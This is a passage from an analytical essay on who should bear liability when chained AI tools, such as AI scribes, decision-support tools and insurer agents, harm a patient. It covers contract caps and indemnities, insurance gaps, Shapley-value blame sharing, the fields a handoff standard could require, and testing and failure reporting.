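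Koppel and Kreda accepted that vendors shouldn't be liable when customers misuse software or when nobody could have known the relevant medical facts. They wanted professional bodies to oppose blanket clauses that free vendors from liability, and the law to recognise vendors' safety duties, much as it does for car makers.

Nobody knows how common the clauses became, because the contracts were confidential. CAP Today quotes Koppel as saying that settlements also keep cases secret, since the hospital, the vendor and the patient all agree to confidentiality or want it. In CAP Today, Allen Wilson of the laboratory software company ClinLab defended the clauses as justified and common throughout the software industry. The Health Care Blog describes such terms as a vendor's opening bid, often accompanied by claims that the software is no substitute for professional judgement. A large hospital could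 negotiate the terms away, but a small practice probably had less success.

### Current AI contracts

Contracts for AI tools contain similar terms. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a study of official guidance on AI scribes, reports that Ontario's guidance warns buyers to be cautious if a vendor disclaims use in "high-risk contexts", because healthcare is usually high-risk. In a contract with doctors, that disclaimer would exclude most of their work. The study adds that a good contract can't replace the clinician's own check of each note.

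The practice extends beyond medicine. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear losses caused by its AI agent. The new EU directive wouldn't change that, because it covers injuries but not lost money.

These examples show that some sellers push losses onto their customers, but not how often customers accept those terms. The confidentiality of contracts makes that as hard to measure for AI as it was for health records. Mello thought in 2024 that hospitals had strong bargaining power because many vendors wanted their business and often their patients' data. Mello advised hospitals to use that power to make developers bear a fair share of liability and to limit disclaimers.

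### Caps and indemnities

A cap limits how much one party can recover from another. Suppose the hospital has paid the patient the full $1 million and company A, now solvent, owes half. If the contract caps A's liability at one year's fees of $200,000, the hospital recovers only $200,000 of the $500,000 and bears the remaining $300,000 itself. A cap based on fees has little connection with the harm, since a cheap tool can injure a patient as badly as an expensive one.

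An indemnity is a promise to reimburse another party for specified losses. If A indemnifies the hospital for errors in A's notes, the hospital can recover from A what it paid the patient. If the hospital indemnifies A, the hospital could end up paying for a scribe error even when the patient sues only A. Buyers should read the cap and the indemnity together, because even a generous indemnity is worth no more than the cap that applies to it.

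These terms bind only the companies that agreed to them. The hospital's contract with A doesn't require company C or E to pay anything. A private contract also can't normally remove the patient's rights against a company the patient never made an agreement with. But the contracts still affect the patient if they leave the liability with a company that can't pay.

### Insurance

If a company fails, its insurance can still pay a claim, provided the policy covers the loss. A doctor's malpractice policy covers professional mistakes. A software company's professional liability policy may cover customers' financial losses but exclude physical injuries, while its general liability policy may cover injuries but exclude those arising from professional services. An injury caused by a false medical note could therefore be covered by neither. Since January 2026, US insurers have also been able to use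 standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because a fault in a shared model can produce many claims at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI scribes and each has a 1 per cent chance of a serious claim in a year. If their risks are independent, an insurer can expect about ten claims and set its prices accordingly. If the risk is instead a bad update to a model they all use, the average is still ten, but the insurer faces a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 claims at once. It must charge enough to survive such a year, limit its total payments or refuse the business.

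An insurer may also improve safety by asking for test results, version records or a cap on how many notes a doctor must sign per hour. To do this well, it must learn what caused past claims, and confidential settlements and missing logs make that harder.

### Developers, integrators or deployers

The main argument for making developers liable is that they can prevent the most errors at the lowest cost. If company A fixes how its scribe records stopped drugs, every hospital using it benefits. Otherwise, thousands of doctors must each catch the same mistake when they check their notes. A also knows more than its customers about the tool's weaknesses, and strict liability would give it a reason to use that knowledge.

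Developers can reply that they don't control what happens to their output. A note that is safe when read by a doctor who remembers the patient may be dangerous when an agent acts on it without asking. If A had to pay for harm from every later use, it might charge more, forbid connections to other tools or leave the market to large companies. This argument is strong when a use is surprising, but weak when A advertises its notes as ready for prescribing and insurance requests, because A then knows what other tools will do with them.

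Integrators can test tools together, which neither A nor C can easily do alone. An integrator could discover that B's system drops the date a drug was stopped, or that C's tool ignores it. Making integrators liable would give them a reason to look for faults that arise only when the tools are combined. But some handoffs, such as the one between D and E, may have no integrator. A contractor that earned $20,000 for connecting two systems also probably could not pay a $1 million claim, and the threat of one could discourage it from connecting competing vendors' products.

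The deployer, in this case the hospital, is usually the easiest party for a patient to identify. The hospital chose the AI scribe, decided how much time doctors had to check its notes and benefited from the work it saved. It also has insurance and may be a large enough customer to demand changes from vendors. With a single claim against the hospital, the patient would not have to work out which of several companies made the mistake.

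Hospitals can reasonably object that they can't inspect a vendor's model or stop it from changing overnight. If only hospitals were liable, a whole organisation would be in the moral crumple zone, blamed for failures it had little control over. A small clinic has neither the staff to test tools nor the power to negotiate. Koppel and Kreda complained that users of health records systems were held responsible for faults they couldn't foresee.

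These arguments conflict less if the party that first pays the patient doesn't have to bear the final cost. The hospital could compensate the patient and then recover the money from A, C or E according to their contributions. This seems fairer than asking an injured person to reconstruct the chain, and the hospital can demand records in its contracts. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* likewise favours strict liability shared among those involved. But recovery would still fail if a contract capped A's share, if A had no insurance or if the hospital couldn't prove where the error began. The hospital would then have a strong reason to avoid A's scribe in future, though A might already have sold it to many other hospitals.

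## Rules a handoff standard could set

To recover money from company A, the hospital has to show what A should have done and didn't do. A technical standard could specify in advance what A should do. A standard is a published description of how products should behave. It creates no liability by itself, and companies are usually free to ignore it, but others can give it force. A hospital can write it into a contract, so that ignoring it becomes a breach. Buyers can refuse products that don't follow it, certifiers can test products against it, and a government can make it compulsory, as the United States did with C-CDA documents.

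In a negligence case, courts can also use a published standard as evidence of what a careful company does, though following it isn't a complete defence. In 1932 a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though radios were not yet in general use in the trade. A company that fully followed a weak handoff standard could likewise be held liable.

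A standard could also supply the agreed check that the US rule on electronic errors depends on. If the hospital and the insurer had both adopted the standard, neither could later deny agreeing to the check.

### Four ways to divide responsibility

The writers of a standard, or of contracts based on it, could choose among at least four rules.

| Rule | Who answers in the warfarin case | What it encourages | Main weakness |
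|---|---|---|---|
| Each party answers for its own output | Company A for the note, C for the warning, E for the refusal | Every company improves its own tool | Nobody answers for a bad combination of tools that each worked as intended |
| The integrator or deployer answers first and recovers from the others | The hospital pays the patient, then claims from A | The hospital tests tools together and demands records before buying | The hospital keeps the loss if A can't pay or a contract caps A's share |
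| Shares follow causal contribution | Everyone whose conduct made the harm more likely, in proportion | Each party reduces the risk it adds | Somebody must estimate what would have happened otherwise |
| A missing record counts as fault unless the party proves otherwise | Company A, if it deleted the recording too early | Companies keep their logs and hand them over | A careful company that loses a file may pay more than a careless one that kept everything |

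The American Medical Association's recent proposal resembles the rule that each party answers for its own output. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the proposal gives physicians, AI developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. The proposal also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). Without this second part, a vendor could accept responsibility for its errors and still use an indemnity to shift the cost back to its customer.

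Under this rule, companies C and E would reply that their outputs were correct for a patient who took warfarin. A standard could weaken that reply by stating what a tool must check before it relies on another tool's output. C would then be accountable for skipping the check as well as for the warning.

The rule on missing records addresses the incentive to withhold them. Suppose the recording would prove that A owes $500,000, and that without it the hospital has a 30 per cent chance of proving this. A can expect to pay $500,000 if it releases the recording and $150,000 if it doesn't. If a missing recording counts as fault, A owes $500,000 either way and gains nothing by withholding or losing the recording. The EU's product liability directive already contains a similar presumption against defendants that fail to disclose evidence.

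Such a rule should cover only the records that the standard requires the company to keep, and only for a stated period. Otherwise the safest policy for every company would be to record everything and delete nothing, which would be bad for patients' privacy.

The rules can also be combined. If the hospital pays first and then recovers from the companies according to each one's causal contribution, the presumption can apply to any company that has no record.

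### Shares in proportion to added risk

To divide the cost by causal contribution, somebody has to turn each contribution into a number. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose a formula. It starts with the probability of harm that party p added:

κ(p) = Pr(harm, given what happened) − Pr(harm, with p's conduct neutralised)

A party's share is proportional to κ(p), but only if it could have foreseen the harm. Let F(p) be 1 if it could and 0 if it couldn't. If the parties bear all the responsibility between them, then:

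share of p = κ(p)·F(p) ÷ the sum of κ·F over all parties

Suppose company A's conduct added 0.3 to the probability of harm, the hospital's added 0.2 and company C's added 0.1.

| Party | Added probability | Share if all three could foresee the harm | Share if C could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 0.3 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| Hospital | 0.2 | 1/3 | 2/5 |
| Company C | 0.1 | 1/6 | 0 |

On a $1 million loss, excusing C would cost A an extra $100,000 and the hospital about $67,000, although neither's conduct was any worse. Hu and colleagues suggest assigning part of the responsibility to institutions, such as regulators or certifiers, that could have closed a gap but didn't. If C's sixth went to them, A and the hospital would keep their original shares. But the formula fixes only the ratio between the parties' shares, so the standard or a court would have to set the institutions' share.

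The test of foresight is what a reasonably informed company in the same role should have expected, so C couldn't avoid its share by never testing its tool on AI-written notes. Under this test, the contents of a handoff can also change the shares. If the warfarin entry arrived labelled as an unconfirmed AI draft, C would find it hard to argue that an error was unforeseeable. But the formula treats foresight as either present or absent, so a small dispute about what C should have expected could decide whether it owes $167,000 or nothing.

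The added probabilities are hard to establish in practice. Hu and colleagues call κ a theoretical anchor that nobody observes directly, and suggest approximating it from logs, replays and controlled tests. If harm occurs in about half of all replays, an investigator would need roughly 770 replays with a party's conduct and 770 without it to estimate the difference to within 0.05. Even then, C's 0.1 could be anything from 0.05 to 0.15. An investigator can rerun software that many times, but can't replay what the doctor did that afternoon or the course of the patient's illness.

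Hu and colleagues trained monitors to watch an agent's run in progress and predict whether it would fail, and the monitors did far better than chance on four sets of tasks. In one set, runs that included a badly aimed search had an estimated failure risk of 0.51, but this doesn't establish that the search caused the failures. The researchers assign part of the responsibility to the developer of the search skill for not specifying its limits, but they based this on their own judgement.

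### When either error would have been enough

The formula fails when two parties each do enough to cause the harm. If we set company A aside, either C's warning or E's refusal would have stopped the treatment without the other, so neither added to the probability of harm, and both shares are zero. Thompson's looser test counts both as causes but doesn't measure how much each contributed.

The Shapley value measures how much each party contributed to the harm. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation. If the parties' conduct is added one party at a time, a party's Shapley value is the average amount by which its conduct raises the probability of harm, taken over every possible order. Whichever of C and E comes first raises the probability from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each gets one half.

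When A's false entry is included again, harm requires A's error and at least one of the other two, since neither C nor E would have gone wrong without the entry. Of the six orders in which the three errors can be added, A's error completes that combination in four, C's in one and E's in one. The table compares the two methods, assuming everyone could foresee the harm. The last two columns also count the doctor's signature as a separate contribution, without which the entry would have gone no further.

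| Party | Hu's formula | Shapley | Hu's formula, with doctor | Shapley, with doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 5/12 |
| Doctor | – | – | 1/2 | 5/12 |
| Company C | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/12 |
| Company E | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/12 |

Shapley values restore a share to C and E, but every share depends on who counts as a party. Listing the doctor separately cuts A's share from two-thirds to five-twelfths. Counting A's model and A's software as two necessary contributions instead of one would raise A's total from two-thirds to five-sixths. A standard would have to settle the list of parties before an accident, because afterwards everyone would argue for the list that suited them. The calculation also needs the probability of harm for every combination of parties, or 64 estimates for five companies and a hospital.

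*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) proposes a way to divide blame within a group. In one example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each fisherman overfishes because he expects at least ten others to do so. None of them could have saved the fish alone, so each one's individual blame is close to zero. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore blame the group first, according to how far it could have reduced the danger and how hard it would have been to coordinate. They then divide the group's blame using Shapley values, the only division that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the whole, the parties' names make no difference, and a party that contributes more to the blame of every possible group never gets a smaller share.

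How much blame companies A to E deserve depends partly on how hard it is for them to coordinate. Fishermen with no common language could hardly have agreed on a limit, so they deserve little blame. Companies with no common way to send corrections have a similar excuse. A handoff standard would provide a common way, so by this reasoning a company that still failed to pass on a correction would deserve more blame than it does now.

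*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies the method to uncertain outcomes. In one example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Had they braked, the first would have had an 80 per cent chance of stopping and the second a 40 per cent chance. Their shares of responsibility are 0.64 and 0.24. The remaining 0.12 is the chance that they would have crashed even if both had braked, and it is assigned to neither car.

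The car with the better chance of stopping gets the larger share of the blame. That seems fair after a crash, but it may discourage companies from giving their tools better ways to catch errors, since a company that does so takes on more blame if its tool fails to use them. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, show more generally that Shapley values don't always reward better performance. They also find that the related Banzhaf index may blame parties too much. Their alternative avoids both problems by assigning too little blame in total.

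Courts have some experience with such divisions. Friedenberg and Halpern cite work by Ferey and Dehez on injury cases in which the damage from each act depends on earlier ones, much as in a chain of AI tools. Ferey and Dehez found that Shapley values agreed well with some earlier case law. A court could probably use Shapley values to estimate shares, but not to calculate exact payments.

### What each handoff could carry

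All four rules work better if the tools pass on more than the statement "takes warfarin". A standard could require six things, most of which MCP and A2A leave optional or omit.

| Duty | Company A's handoff to B in the warfarin case | How a tester could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | "AI draft", with a link to the relevant seconds of the recording | Follow the link and listen |
| Stated uncertainty | "Current use not confirmed by the doctor" | Compare error rates for confirmed and unconfirmed entries |
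| Model version | The version of the scribe that wrote the note | Update the scribe and see whether the field changes |
| Responsible party | An organisation and a role, with a working address | Send a question and time the answer |
| Log retention | The date until which A will keep the recording and log | Ask for an old record |
| Notice of correction | An identifier for the entry, which later notices can quote | Correct the entry and see which tools find out |

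Uncertainty is the hardest of these to standardise. If A's scribe and another company's scribe both give an entry a confidence of 0.9, the two numbers must mean the same thing for C's tool to use them correctly. A tester could collect 1,000 entries marked 0.9 from each product and check that about 900 are right. Testing could also expose a company that marks everything as doubtful so that later companies share the blame, because its doubtful entries would be wrong no more often than other companies' ordinary ones. A plain status such as "confirmed by the doctor" is less precise but much easier to verify. The standard could also forbid tools from changing "possible" to "certain" without recording the new evidence.

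The responsible party should be a role rather than a named person, because people leave. In *AI Safety in Health Systems*, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) describe how Duke Health, a US health system, gives every AI tool a clinical owner and a model owner. They recommend that hospitals reassign these duties whenever someone changes jobs. They also want vendors to highlight version changes that may affect patients' safety. The owners would then know when to repeat their tests.

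A standard could set different retention periods for different records. The scribe's version, the text of the entry and a hash of the recording take up little space and reveal little, so A could keep them for as long as a patient can sue. The recording is more private, so A might delete it after, say, a year, unless somebody has questioned the note by then.

A notice of correction has to reach everyone who used the entry. No company in the chain knows all the others, so each would have to keep a list of its recipients and forward the notice to them. If each company forwarded 95 per cent of notices, independently of the others, only about 86 per cent would get from A through B and D to E. The standard should therefore require recipients to acknowledge the notice and senders to repeat it until they do.

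Forwarding the notice isn't enough to help the patient, because E could acknowledge it and leave the refusal in place. The acknowledgement should state what E did, such as reopening the decision or finding that the entry had made no difference. The notice should also identify who made the correction and on what evidence, because a false correction would spread as efficiently as a true one.

### Naming people before anything goes wrong

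Fields in a message identify who is responsible for one entry. Somebody must also be responsible for the arrangement as a whole. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, propose that no clinical AI tool should go into use without an accountability-chain document. It would name who is responsible for:

- developing the model
- integrating it with other systems
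- testing it locally
- monitoring it
- reviewing incidents
- training users
- suspending the tool

A handoff standard would also list the points where one party hands over to another, what each party must report, and whom to contact if the tool gets worse or harms someone.

Filling in such a document would have been useful in the warfarin case even if nobody read it again. The hospital would probably have found a name for most entries but none for integration, and it would have been much better to discover that gap before the first consultation than after an injury.

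A handoff standard should do more than name one person who can suspend a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) separates the power to override a tool immediately, the power to stop its use across a unit, and the decision that it is safe to switch on again. A nurse might need to override a tool at three in the morning, while a committee could take a week to decide whether to switch it back on. The article also suggests drills to test whether the plan works.

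Hu and colleagues propose a similar "responsibility envelope", in which each party tells those downstream its obligations and when it can step in. This suits a chain with several owners better than a document that one hospital writes for itself. The hospital can't appoint anyone at the insurer, but company E could state in its envelope which role reopens a refusal and how quickly.

No evidence supports either proposal yet. Yang and colleagues' article is a viewpoint that illustrates the framework with three representative deployments, and they did not directly consult regulators, clinicians, patients or developers. A document can also name someone who lacks the time or power to do the job, which would create another moral crumple zone.

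### Testing tools together

During certification of health record software, several vendors worked mainly to pass the official C-CDA validator and still produced faulty documents. A test of handoffs should therefore measure what happens at the end of the chain. A tester could play the sentence "I stopped warfarin in March" to A's scribe and check whether C's tool gives a warning and whether E's agent refuses the drug. Further tests could remove a date, insert a contradiction or send a correction halfway through. Tests should also include any feedback loop, because adding a loop more than doubled the total error in the simulation of office tools.

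At connectathons, developers connect their products and try to exchange data. These events can reveal that two companies have read the same sentence of a standard differently, while the engineers who can fix the problem are present. But success between two prepared systems, as with the AI labels at HL7's September 2025 event, is weak evidence that products will work together in a busy hospital, where one may be three versions behind.

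Hu and colleagues would require tests of every combination of components that could be active together, but the number of combinations is a serious obstacle. Ontario alone approved 20 scribes, which would form 1,000 chains with five record systems and ten decision-support tools. Testing each neighbouring pair would take 150 tests, and testing each product against a shared reference system would take only 35, though these methods miss more. For example, testing against a reference system that handles stop dates properly would not reveal that B's system drops them. A reasonable plan would be to test every product against the reference system, and then have each hospital test the chain it intends to use.

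Even single tools rarely get a demanding test. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) examined every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared or approved by December 2025. It linked 34 of the 1,357, or 2.5 per cent, to a registered trial. Thirty of those trials were prospective, meaning researchers planned the study before collecting the data. Only three measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or ability to function. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the search relied on trial links in the agency's summaries.

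An earlier count found that prospective testing was more common, but randomised trials were still rare. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Of the 305 whose summaries reported how the data were collected, 49 used only prospective data and four used both prospective and retrospective data. Six devices had a randomised trial.

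Company A's scribe and company D's agent might not appear in either count, because many documentation and administrative tools fall outside the agency's authority. Angus, Khera and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, describe very limited evaluation of how such tools affect health, and say that a tool's effects depend heavily on its interface, its users' training and the setting. So even if a certificate showed that A's notes carry the right fields, a hospital would still have to find out whether its own doctors read them.

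### Sharing reports of failures

Testing before use will miss some faults, so hospitals also need to hear about faults found at other hospitals. ECRI, a US non-profit that has collected reports of problems with medical devices since 1972, extended its reporting network in 2026 to errors and near misses involving AI. Reporting is free and confidential. ECRI's experts investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if they identify a danger. By November it had begun to receive AI reports, according to Health Data Management. It also had a contract with the Food and Drug Administration to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in everyday use.

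ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly in charge of safety, quality or compliance. Thirty-one per cent had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34 per cent had not, and 35 per cent were unsure. Nine per cent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is too small to give a national rate, but it is worrying that so many were unsure, because most respondents' jobs require them to know about errors.

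Chaining tools makes errors harder to report correctly. A doctor who reports company C's false warning may not know that company A's scribe caused it, so the report goes into the file on C's product. Joyce and colleagues warn that staff may blame the wrong thing or report nothing, partly because they don't always know that a tool uses AI. Duke Health's reporting form has a box for AI involvement, and ticking it brings in a specialist reviewer. If the warning arrived with its source label and model versions, the form could record the whole chain automatically.

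Error reports alone can't show which tool is safest. Ten reports about an AI scribe that wrote a million notes suggest a lower error rate than five about one that wrote 100,000, and a hospital that reports errors honestly will look worse than one that doesn't. ECRI or a regulator would also need to know how much each tool is used, and the companies have those figures.

Hospitals may also fear that a report will end up in a lawsuit. Joyce and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider legal protection for those who share information, but such protection could hide evidence from the injured patient. US law already makes a workable distinction for reports to certified patient safety organisations, generally shielding the analysis prepared for the organisation but not the original medical record. A standard could treat logs the same way, keeping the hospital's frank discussion of the warfarin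 error private but not the recording.

### Cost, small firms and rules made too early

Much of the cost of following these rules is the same whatever a company's size. If logging, testing and paperwork cost $200,000 a year, a start-up with ten hospital customers must recover $20,000 from each, while a vendor with 1,000 customers needs only $200 from each. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposals could shut out small developers and burden community hospitals, leaving a few large firms in control without making patients safer.

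Hu and colleagues reply that a lack of trust holds back the use of AI agents more than the cost of records does. They may be right about the overall market, but the start-up still has to pay its $200,000 before anyone trusts it. Free reference software and shared test recordings would help it more. The duties also differ greatly in how long they take to meet. One engineer added much of HL7's labelling guide to a product in about a day, whereas a prospective trial can take years.

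Too much paperwork can itself cause harm by taking staff away from patients. Yang and colleagues suggest scaling the requirements to a tool's independence and the consequences of an error. In a hospital, the full set would apply to an agent that can cause a refusal of treatment, and hardly any would apply to one that books meeting rooms. They admit that nobody has yet worked out how to set the thresholds. Chains make this harder, because a harmless summarising tool becomes dangerous when somebody connects it to prescribing.

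A standard can also come too soon. A handoff standard built around MCP's session IDs in 2025 would have needed rewriting after the July 2026 release, which abolished sessions. This is a good reason to write the duties without tying them to one protocol. A duty such as "The recipient must be able to find out which model wrote this entry" would still have applied after the change. If the duties are vague, however, two companies can both comply and still be unable to read each other's answers.

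HL7's practice of publishing standards for trial use is a sensible compromise. A standards body could make source labels, named roles and correction notices compulsory fairly soon, because testers can already check whether they work. It could keep numerical confidence scores on trial until a score of 0.9 meant the same thing from one company's AI scribe as from another's.
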